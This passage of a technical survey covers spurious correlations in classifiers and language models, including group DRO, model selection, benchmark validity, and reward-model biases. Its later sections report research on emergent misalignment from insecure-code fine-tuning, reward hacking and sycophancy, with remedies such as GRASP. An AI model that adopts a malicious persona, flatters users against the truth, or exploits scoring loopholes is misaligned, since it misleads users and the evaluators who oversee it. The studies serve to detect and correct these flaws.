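The second effect fades if training continues long enough, because at large margins adding $\Delta$ amounts to ordinary reweighting. The balanced max-margin method avoids this by multiplying the margins instead.

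The method doesn't need group labels for training, because a second, deliberately biased network estimates each example's spurious feature. When only 0.5% of examples were minority examples, its accuracy was 6.0 points higher than the best earlier method's on colored digits and 4.6 points higher on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The full method also blends existing examples to create new minority ones, so these gains don't measure the effect of the loss alone.

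### Correlations that the group labels miss

A group label usually records the one spurious feature the dataset's designers had in mind. The tinted images of cats and dogs contained a correlation that nobody would have labelled, and Lynch and colleagues still found a gap after removing every correlation they could name.

An incomplete set of groups can make group DRO harmful. Suppose that training can produce two classifiers with these error rates:

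| Classifier | First labelled group | Second labelled group | Unlabelled group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Group DRO on the labelled groups | 8% | 8% | 30% |

Group DRO ranks the second classifier above the first because the worst error among the labelled groups falls from 20% to 8%, even though the worst error over all groups rises from 20% to 30%.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that whenever data is divided into two or more groups, at least one group is risky to omit. If group DRO is trained without that group, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. The theorem doesn't establish how often harm occurs or how large it is.

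They also measured the effect of partial knowledge by revealing one demographic identity at a time in CivilComments, then testing the models on all identities. Their own method, MARLA, finds the directions in feature space where a trained network's low-confidence examples concentrate and corrects the logits only along those directions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Only "Black" known | Only "LGBTQ" known | Only "Muslim" known |
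|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Group DRO | 66.7 | 62.9 | 63.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 66.5 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| MARLA | 66.1 | 66.8 | 65.2 |

Incomplete labels were much better than none here. But balancing toxic and non-toxic comments already gives most of the possible gain on CivilComments, so it may not matter much which identity the researchers reveal.

Results on GRACE, a registry of heart patients, were less reassuring. Mixup trains on blends of two examples and uses no group labels in training, so the labels can affect its results only through model selection. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.3% when the researchers selected models by accuracy on the worst class, 88.3% when they used all the groups, and 52.3% when they used age groups alone. ERM's accuracy stayed between 91% and 94% in all three cases, so a change in the test groups can't explain Mixup's drop.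 Unstable training may explain part of it, since the figures are averages over only three runs.

Group labels can also be wrong. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, studied this with images of digits in five classes, where the background color matched the class in 99.5% of the images. Giving 0.1% of the images a wrong label lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9% for group DRO and from 76.8% to 64.2% for group balancing, which draws the same number of examples from each group.

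Nearly all the mislabelled images come from the majority groups, and the wrong label moves them into a minority group. The minority groups contained only 0.5% of the images before the errors, so even a few errors leave about one in six of their examples mislabelled. Group DRO then gives these examples extra weight.

### How model selection can decide a comparison

Suppose that two models have the following accuracies, the same for both classes:

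| Model | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average with 5% minority examples | Average with 50% minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | 97.1% | 79.5% |
| B | 95% | 95% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

If the validation data have the same group proportions as the Waterbirds training set, average accuracy selects model A and worst-group accuracy selects model B. A researcher who tunes one method by average accuracy and another by worst-group accuracy could therefore find a 35-point gap between them, even if both methods produce the same models.

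The composition of the validation set matters as much as its labels. If we select by average accuracy, we choose model B once minority examples make up more than about 10% of the set, even if nobody labels the groups. But building a balanced validation set like that of Waterbirds requires knowing which correlation will fail later, and methods without group labels are supposed to work without that knowledge.

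Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much the criterion for selecting models matters on real datasets. They compared ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO with four simple ways of balancing the data: reweighting or subsampling, by class or by group. Reweighting here means drawing examples from small classes or groups more often. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random hyperparameter settings and ran each five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column shows the average over the datasets when they selected models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy.

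| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, selected without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighted classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Subsampled classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
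| Subsampled groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Balancing the groups performed as well as group DRO, within the variation between runs, except on MultiNLI. Subsampling was also about seven times as fast. The methods that train without group labels performed similarly, except that subsampling the classes did poorly on CivilComments.

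Group labels helped more in validation than in training. Without them in the validation set, group DRO fell by 14.9 points, well below ordinary ERM selected with those labels. Subsampling the groups also overtook group DRO, and Just Train Twice fell from slightly above ERM to below it.

Subsampling the groups lost the least, which fits the memorization account, because subsampling depends less on regularization than reweighting does. When the researchers considered only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, subsampling the groups lost 1.5 points and reweighting them lost 12. The result for reweighted classes also depends on stopping at a good time, since LaBonte and colleagues observed a collapse later in training.

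Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is an exception because its cue appears in only a small part of the data. Complete balancing then discards or underuses many examples to remove a mild correlation. Group DRO can instead adjust each group's weight according to its actual loss.

### Selecting models without group labels

Measuring accuracy on the worst class requires only the ordinary class labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested it as a rule for selecting models in SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets with more than 10,000 trained models, and found it surprisingly effective. One likely reason is that the group with the lowest accuracy often belongs to the rarer class, such as blond people in CelebA or waterbirds in Waterbirds, so low accuracy on the group tends to lower accuracy on the class. The rule would fail for models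 A and B above because both classes are equally affected. With 5% minority examples in each class, it would select model A.

Gourabathina and colleagues used this rule to test methods with no group knowledge. The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, with and without group labels in the validation set.

| Dataset | ERM, without | Just Train Twice, without | Just Train Twice, with | MARLA, without | MARLA, with |
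|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 69.7 | 69.6 |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets. Its results with group labels come from the original paper, so differences in implementation may explain part of the drop in accuracy. MARLA's accuracy was nearly the same with and without group labels, and the same researchers produced both sets of results. MARLA's Waterbirds result still benefits from the balanced validation set.

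Another way to reduce the need for selection is to avoid having to choose when to stop training the first network, the setting that needs selection most. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applies a fixed perturbation to every training image after the network has finished training. Predictions flip far more often for minority examples. The suggested reason is that the network has memorized these examples through details of each image, which are easier to disturb than a shared rule. Rebalancing the data with the detected examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% without group labels at any stage, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels.

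Even correct group labels help little when the validation set has almost no minority examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately created this situation to imitate medical applications with little data. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with 8 in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each minority group. They found that model selection became unreliable.

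For example, suppose one model classifies 90% of a minority group correctly and another 60%. If the validation set has two images from that group, the worse model scores higher 7% of the time and the two models tie 38% of the time. Comparing their scores would therefore not identify the better model almost half the time.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method that worked most consistently in their study, doesn't use group labels. It makes small changes to each image until the network's prediction flips. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the class has really changed. If only the watermark or the background has changed, the altered image joins the training set with its original label, which adds examples to the minority groups. The share of alterations that really changed the class is also used to select a model. The method still needs outside knowledge about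 which features matter, but gets it from the teacher's judgments. An automatic alternative, which groups images by the pixels that influenced the network's predictions, had difficulty with complex features and very small groups.

### Why rankings differ between benchmarks

Even with perfect labels, the best method depends on how easy the spurious feature is to learn. Joshi and colleagues varied this by changing the size of the colored patch behind their digits. Worst-group accuracy in percent was:

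| Size of the patch | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| Medium | 66.0 | 65.0 | 90.4 | 92.9 |
| Small | 97.0 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 95.8 |

Just Train Twice does as well as the methods that use group labels when the patch is large, but no better than ERM when the patch is medium-sized. With the medium patch, the network learns the color more slowly, and its errors are never mostly minority examples during training. In another test, where the position of the colored pixels varied widely, ERM reached 86.4% and Just Train Twice averaged 32.5%. The standard deviation for Just Train Twice was 43.7 points, so it must have failed almost completely in some runs.

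Joshi and colleagues also built SpuCoAnimals, a set of 42,000 training photographs with two correlations. Waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land, while small dogs mostly appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. With a small ResNet trained from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for ERM, 11.8% for Just Train Twice, 31.2% for SPARE and 36.7% for group DRO. Group balancing with data augmentation did best, at 49.1%. SPARE had reached 91.6% on Waterbirds in the same study with a pretrained network, so the lack of pretraining probably explains much of the drop, in addition to the second correlation. The group labels came from the image-text model CLIP, so some may be wrong.

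Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared how methods ranked on different datasets in the SubpopBench results. Deep Feature Reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in different contexts. Across all methods, those with higher accuracy on Waterbirds tended to have lower accuracy on NICO++.

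To find out what each benchmark measures, they compared an ERM model with a reweighted one:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst test group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst test group} \mid \text{ERM model})}.$$

A large $K$ means that the spurious correlation is a major source of difficulty, because weakening it helps the worst group a lot. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds but $-0.47$ for NICO++, where reweighting made predictions for the worst group less accurate. Some NICO++ groups have no training examples at all, so a method has to handle combinations that were absent from training. Waterbirds and NICO++ therefore pose different problems, and there is little reason to expect the same method to perform best on both.

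Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the ranking of methods should resemble the rankings on benchmarks with a similar $K$. ImageNetBG, which tests recognition on changed backgrounds, failed all three. MultiNLI failed the third, which casts some doubt on the one dataset where group DRO clearly beat balancing. But they note that $K$ is not comparable between image and text models, and CivilComments is the only other text dataset they used, so failing the third condition is only weak evidence against MultiNLI.

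They advise choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. In their test, this gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets. On average, it was only 0.3 points better than using group DRO on every dataset, whereas using a simple resampling method on every dataset was 0.8 points better than group DRO. Calculating $K$ also requires group labels.

### The baseline changes from paper to paper

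Reported worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds ranges from 51.6% in the simple setup of Octadion and colleagues to 85.5% in the comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues obtained 65.7%, 74.9% and 80.1% in a single study, depending on data augmentation and early stopping. The size of a method's gain therefore depends heavily on the ERM result next to it:

| Waterbirds comparison | ERM | Just Train Twice | Labels used for selection |
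|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 72.6 | 86.7 | groups |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 85.6 | groups |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | 69.1 | 71.2 | classes |

In the first two rows, Just Train Twice's accuracy differs by only about one point, but its gain over ERM shrinks from 14.1 points to 0.1 because the second team's ERM was much better. In the third row, the gain is small because Just Train Twice did worse.

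Ranking methods by figures from different papers is misleading. Kumar's method improved on its own baseline by 23.5 points, but its accuracy of 80.8% is still below the best-tuned ERM's. This doesn't show that the method is worse, because the tuned ERM was selected using group labels, which Kumar's method didn't use.

### What a fair test would report

In a fair test, researchers would tune ERM as thoroughly as the new method, with the same pretrained network, augmentation and number of hyperparameter settings. They would also report which labels each method used for training, refitting the last layer and model selection, since "no group labels" often refers only to training. Reporting results for models selected with and without group labels would show whether the new method's advantage depends on the selection rule.

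Researchers should also report the group sizes in the validation set and the variation between runs. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each. At 85% accuracy, the standard error for a group of that size is 3.1 points, which is more than many of the reported differences between methods. So if researchers use this set to choose the best of 50 settings, their choice depends partly on chance.

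Researchers need to test a new method on several datasets, with spurious cues of different strengths and at least one group that neither training nor model selection takes into account. Otherwise, the method may succeed only because they identified the relevant cues or groups in advance.

Worst-group accuracy should not be the only measure of a remedy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that it trades off against other measures, including worst-case precision. Precision is the share of examples given a label that really have it. The effect can be large. In CelebA, non-blond men are 48 times as common as blond men. Suppose that a classifier is right about 45% of blond men and 99.5% of non-blond men. Of the men it labels blond, 65% are blond. If a remedy brings accuracy to 90% for both groups, the accuracy of the worse group doubles, but only 16% of the men labelled blond are now blond.

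## Spurious cues in language-model fine-tuning and reward models

Worst-group accuracy requires a short list of labels and a short list of values for the spurious feature, and a language model that writes free-form text has neither. Many different answers to a question can be good, and the features that might mislead the model, such as length, tone or political slant, vary by degree and overlap. Some of them cannot vary separately. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks, so some combinations of length and number of exclamation marks hardly exist.

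Sometimes every training example has the unwanted feature, so there is no minority group to reweight or to balance by subsampling. People also cannot label a feature they have not thought of. This is an extreme case of incomplete group labels.

### An unwanted trait that comes with the task

Both difficulties occur in emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about ethics or history. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues explain this as a spurious correlation that the data collection created.

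Betley's team produced the code by instructing another model to write subtle vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore teaches a task (writing insecure code) together with a trait (a malicious persona). The broad misalignment did not appear in a control experiment that presented the same code as serving an educational purpose, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

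Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over personas $p$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x).$$

A pretrained model adapts its persona to the prompt. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes a malicious persona more likely for all prompts, including those on subjects absent from the dataset.

### Finding the trait in the weight update

Their method uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction $\Delta W$ to each. They treat $\Delta W$ as proportional to the sum of the gradients of the $N$ training examples, and split each gradient into a part for the trait and a part for the task. The theory rests on three assumptions:

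- The trait is coherent. Its part of the gradient is always a positive multiple of the same matrix, $u_S v_S^\top$. The vector $v_S$ describes the internal pattern that triggers the trait, and $u_S$ describes how the trait changes the output. The average multiple is $\bar\alpha$.
- The task is complex. Its average gradient $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions, for example one for each type of security flaw. The rest of the task gradient is independent noise of size $\tau$.
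- The link between trait and task surprises the pretrained model. The model can already write some code, but it has no reason to expect a malicious author, so $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than $\|\mu_T\|$.

The trait's gradients all point the same way and add up, while the task's gradients spread out. The strongest direction in $\Delta W$ should therefore be the trait. Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the first singular vectors of $\Delta W$, which describe this direction. Theorem 1 gives

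$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S| \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} - O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where a value of 1 would mean perfect recovery. With unlimited data, a task gradient half as large as the trait gradient and spread over 25 directions gives a bound of 0.8. If the same task gradient had only one direction, the bound would be zero and so uninformative.

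The measured updates have one dominant direction. On two of the three datasets, the first singular value was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times the second, and later ones fell by factors of only 1.1 to 1.4. These ratios don't show what the direction encodes. $\Delta W$ has a first singular direction even if the theorem's assumptions fail, and that direction might then encode the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it.

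### Blocking the trait with GRASP

The remedy, called GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), trains the model twice:

1. Fine-tune with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, compute the first singular vectors $u$ and $v$ of the update, then discard the update.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, but replace each gradient matrix $g$ with $g - (u^\top g\, v)\,u v^\top$.

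In coordinates where $u$ and $v$ are the first axes, the third step sets one entry of the gradient matrix to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The model keeps what pretraining stored in that direction, and fine-tuning cannot add to it. Earlier methods delete the direction from the model's activations, which may also delete information that the task needs. According to Theorem 2, the projection removes nearly all of the trait's gradient and at most a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the task's gradient.

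AdamW rescales gradients before applying them, so it could still reintroduce the trait. Little of it came back in one model, where the component along the blocked direction averaged 1.5% of the size of the whole update after GRASP, compared with 72% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first tested a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They asked each fine-tuned version eight general questions, 100 times each, and gave it 1,000 new coding tasks. Vulnerable code counts as success on these tasks because the dataset teaches the model to write it. The table gives percentages. The two methods in the middle of the table need labeled examples of the trait.

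| Method | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | Misaligned answers, all | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| Deleting labeled directions from activations | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Blocking gradients along a labeled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

After three epochs, GRASP had removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the ordinary model's task score. Because the original model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time, this amounted to 97% of the gain from fine-tuning. With the same two epochs as ordinary fine-tuning, GRASP kept 86% of the gain. This is strong evidence that the first direction carried the misalignment and little of the task, but the eight test questions cover few of the situations in which a malicious persona could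 appear.

The second dataset contains 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice. With a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, GRASP lowered the rate of misaligned answers to the general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. The model's score for following the style of the medical data stayed at 2.28 out of 5. Deleting the same direction from the activations during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned but raised the style score to 2.85, so neither method was better on both measures. The two methods' misalignment rates correspond to roughly 4 and 10 answers out of 800, a difference that could be due to chance.

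The third dataset contained 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Fine-tuning the small chat model on these posts raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP it rose only to 0.397, so the method removed a little more than half of the drift. The substance of the model's financial advice, scored from 0 to 5, fell from 1.69 before fine-tuning to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 after GRASP, so there was no task gain for GRASP to preserve.

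This dataset is also the only one of the three with examples that lack the trait. Its creators had labeled the political leaning of every post, so they could have balanced the data, but their comparison doesn't include that simpler remedy.

### Compressing the update afterwards

While GRASP blocks the strongest direction of the update, *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) discards the weakest ones. After fine-tuning all the weights, the method computes the singular value decomposition of the change in each weight matrix and keeps only the largest singular values, without any retraining.

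They tested three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification datasets, including CivilComments and MNLI. In all 12 combinations, compression narrowed the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, by 23% to 68%, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. (They mention a factor of five in their abstract, but a 68% reduction is a factor of about three.) Keeping 5% to 20% of the singular values worked best. Keeping the smallest values instead destroyed accuracy faster than it closed the gap.

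The compression uses no group labels. But the reported figures are the largest reductions within the two-point limit, and finding them required measuring the gap, which needs group labels. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that part of the gain may come from moving the model back towards its original weights.

The two methods may be compatible because they deal with different kinds of cue. A persona that runs through every example, and that the original model was unlikely to produce, should cause one large, consistent change. A cue such as word overlap in MNLI is less consistent, and Sun and Troitskii suspect that its effects end up among the weaker directions. One of their experiments supports this distinction. They added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one. Compression then improved the model only by undoing the fine-tuning, with accuracy rising from about 51% towards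 the original model's 87% as the update shrank. The marker's effect was evidently not confined to the weak directions. Neither team tested the other's method, so it remains unclear how to tell in advance whether to remove the strong directions or the weak ones.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training is another way to correct a model without labels. It rewards the model for giving similar outputs to related inputs or across repeated attempts. For example, a model can write a draft, revise it, and train on its own revision. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave each model one of four flaws, then tested seven such methods on these models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

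The effect depended on the flaw. The five methods that train on the model's own answers reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) in 63%. They reduced sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong) in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. The fourth flaw was an ordinary spurious correlation. Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance had particular ratings in training, and the link reversed in the test. This flaw decreased in 50% of runs, so the methods had no systematic effect on it.

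The sycophancy flaw also involves a perfect spurious correlation. Africa and Mani created it with arithmetic problems in which the user suggested an answer that was always correct, so a model could fit every training example either by checking the arithmetic or by agreeing with the user. In the test the suggested answers were wrong, and the models often agreed anyway. If a model consistently agrees with the user, training it for consistency strengthens that tendency.

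Africa and Mani compared this with training on a single answer per prompt, without selection or revision. Training on single answers reduced sycophancy by an average of 0.7 points, while training on revised answers increased it by 7.8. The selection or revision step therefore seems to cause the increase. On average, consistency training had almost no effect on sycophancy in instruction-tuned Llama models, but increased it by 19.8 points in the base versions.

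### How reward models come to favor length and agreement

Developers often train language models on human preferences. Raters compare two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

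This is the logistic loss, with the difference in scores as the margin. So a reward model classifies pairs of responses, and it can use any feature that helps predict which response the raters chose.

Suppose that raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the longer one scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Reinforcement learning then makes this small bias much larger. It typically maximizes the score minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the best possible model is

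$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a score advantage of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 58. Responses that flatter the user can benefit in the same way if raters like being agreed with.

Length is only partly a spurious feature, because a longer response can be more complete, and a good reward model should score completeness higher. But length is also linked to hedging, sycophancy and the padding that models add when uncertain. The direction of the bias can vary with the task. In one set of experiments on mathematics, ordinary reward models favored shorter solutions.

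Lamparth and colleagues measured the link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 language-model responses to Reddit posts whose authors had behaved badly, according to other users. After controlling for the model and the prompt, responses that took the author's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, so penalizing length could favor sycophancy.

### Separating preference from style inside the reward model

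Two remedies from 2026 do not require naming the spurious feature in advance. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the reward model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part determines the score, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second predictor is trained to predict the raters' choice from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network is trained to prevent this. The network must also be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, so that it can't discard information.

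On new data of the same kind as the training data, the model agreed with the raters on 72.3% of dialogue pairs, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. The average score it gave mathematical solutions hardly changed with their length. Yang and colleagues then added a stock phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of the preferred and 20% of the rejected responses in training. In the test, they added it to both kinds of response at the same rate. Training with the phrase lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points and their model's by 1.7 points. They describe this as a test of sycophancy, but it measures sensitivity to a phrase, not whether the model favors agreement with a mistaken user.

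The split doesn't fully explain this result. Training removes anything that predicts the raters' choice from the non-causal part, and when only one response in a training pair had the phrase, raters chose that response 94% of the time. The training therefore separates predictive features from unpredictive ones, whether or not they are spurious. The limit on information may matter more. InfoRM, an earlier reward model with such a limit but no split, lost 4.0 points, so it achieved three quarters of the improvement over the standard model.

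Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used the prompt as an additional source of information. If a response addresses the prompt, the prompt's meaning should be recoverable from the response. They trained a decoder to recover it, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The four responses differ in length and style, so the decoder has to rely mostly on what they share.

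Let $s$ be the decoder's squared error for a response. They add this error to the loss,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

where $k$ is a constant. For a sufficiently flexible model, the sum $r + ks$ now plays the role of the ordinary score. The learned score is therefore the ordinary score minus $ks$, which penalizes responses that stray from the prompt.

The decoder had a lower error for the original response than for a longer or more sycophantic rewrite in 87.7% of 300 cases, or 79.3% when training used only one response per prompt. It did no better than chance (48.7%) at telling the responses raters preferred from those they rejected, so its error is useful as a correction but does not measure quality.

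Adding the correction raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 83.2% to 86.8%. A 2-billion-parameter model improved from 72.5% to 74.5%, while an existing method that augments the training data reached 75.5%. With the correction, the larger model also scored long and short versions of the same response almost equally. Accuracy on safety questions fell in both models, from 83.2% to 79.1% in the smaller one, because refusing a harmful request means not doing what the prompt asks.

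The theory behind this method assumes that style is independent of what the prompt asks for. This assumption is doubtful for length, since some requests call for a long answer.

### When removing one bias shifts another

Both teams mostly evaluated their reward models on fixed sets of responses, but they also tested them by training a language model to optimize the score. The two tests can give very different results. In the mathematics experiments of Yang and colleagues, InfoRM agreed with the correct preference in 66.1% of pairs and the standard reward model in 67.9%. After reinforcement learning, the language model trained with InfoRM solved 48.0% of the problems and the one trained with the standard reward model solved 67.8%.

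Lamparth and colleagues studied what optimization does after researchers remove a single bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an existing reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response. They used three values of $\lambda$ and four training runs for each. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, the averages changed as follows:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
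|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence that the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the decline. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the pressure that had favored length now favors confidence.

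The mechanism is less clear. Leaving out "I'm not sure, but" also shortens the response, so confidence could rise because hedging adds length, even if the reward model did not reward confidence. The experiment also used only one small model and one reward model. A similar substitution had appeared earlier in image classifiers, where Just Train Twice reduced reliance on the background in UrbanCars but increased reliance on the nearby object.

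A simple model shows why a fixed test set can miss the problem. Let the score be length + confidence + quality, with quality as the only thing that matters, and let the starting model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution in which each feature has variance 1. Optimization shifts the average of each feature by its total covariance with the score, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the score therefore changes average confidence by $-\rho_{LC}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_{LQ}/\beta$, where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting model's responses. Lamparth and colleagues use four cases, shown here for $\beta = 1$:

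| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The reward model and the fixed test set are the same in all four cases, and only the starting language model differs. No score computed on that test set can distinguish the outcomes, even if it includes the true quality of every response. Measuring quality and the other features in the optimized model's own responses does distinguish them. (The definition counts any shift in another spurious feature, even a fall in confidence as in the third row. A correlation of −0.5 would make confidence rise instead.)

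Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method that removes the overall correlation between a reward model's scores and response length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favored shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original. The researchers also surveyed 30 studies of such remedies and found that none reported enough to rule out the possibility that one bias had replaced another. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model from at least two starting models, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

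### What carries over from the theory of classifiers

Much of the mathematics applies directly to reward models. If the internal features stay fixed, the last layer is a linear classifier acting on the difference between two responses' features. The results about gradient descent and the max-margin classifier then hold whenever some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly. A known cue, such as length, also divides the pairs into groups. Raters chose the longer response in the majority group and the shorter one in the minority group. Researchers could reweight or subsample these groups as they do with Waterbirds.

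Unlike in Waterbirds, raters of human preferences often disagree, so quality is a noisy core feature. Response length can therefore improve predictions on the training data, as the background does when photographs are blurred. Theories about easy tasks, where networks rely on a cue they don't need, are less relevant here.

Theories about minority groups explain little about the insecure code and the medical advice, where every example has the trait. The closest result for classifiers is the experiment with stacked images in which the digit always matched the label. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had to develop a separate theory, which starts from a pretrained model instead of random weights. The evidence for it is indirect, because they measured the whole update and the effect of blocking its strongest direction, but not the separate gradients of the trait and the task. A persona is easier to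 learn than a varied task, which also resembles simplicity bias, but none of these experiments varied the persona's complexity to test the connection.

The largest difference is in how the data change after training. For a classifier, the researcher decides which backgrounds appear in the test set, whereas in reinforcement learning the language model shifts the distribution of responses towards whatever the reward model overrates.
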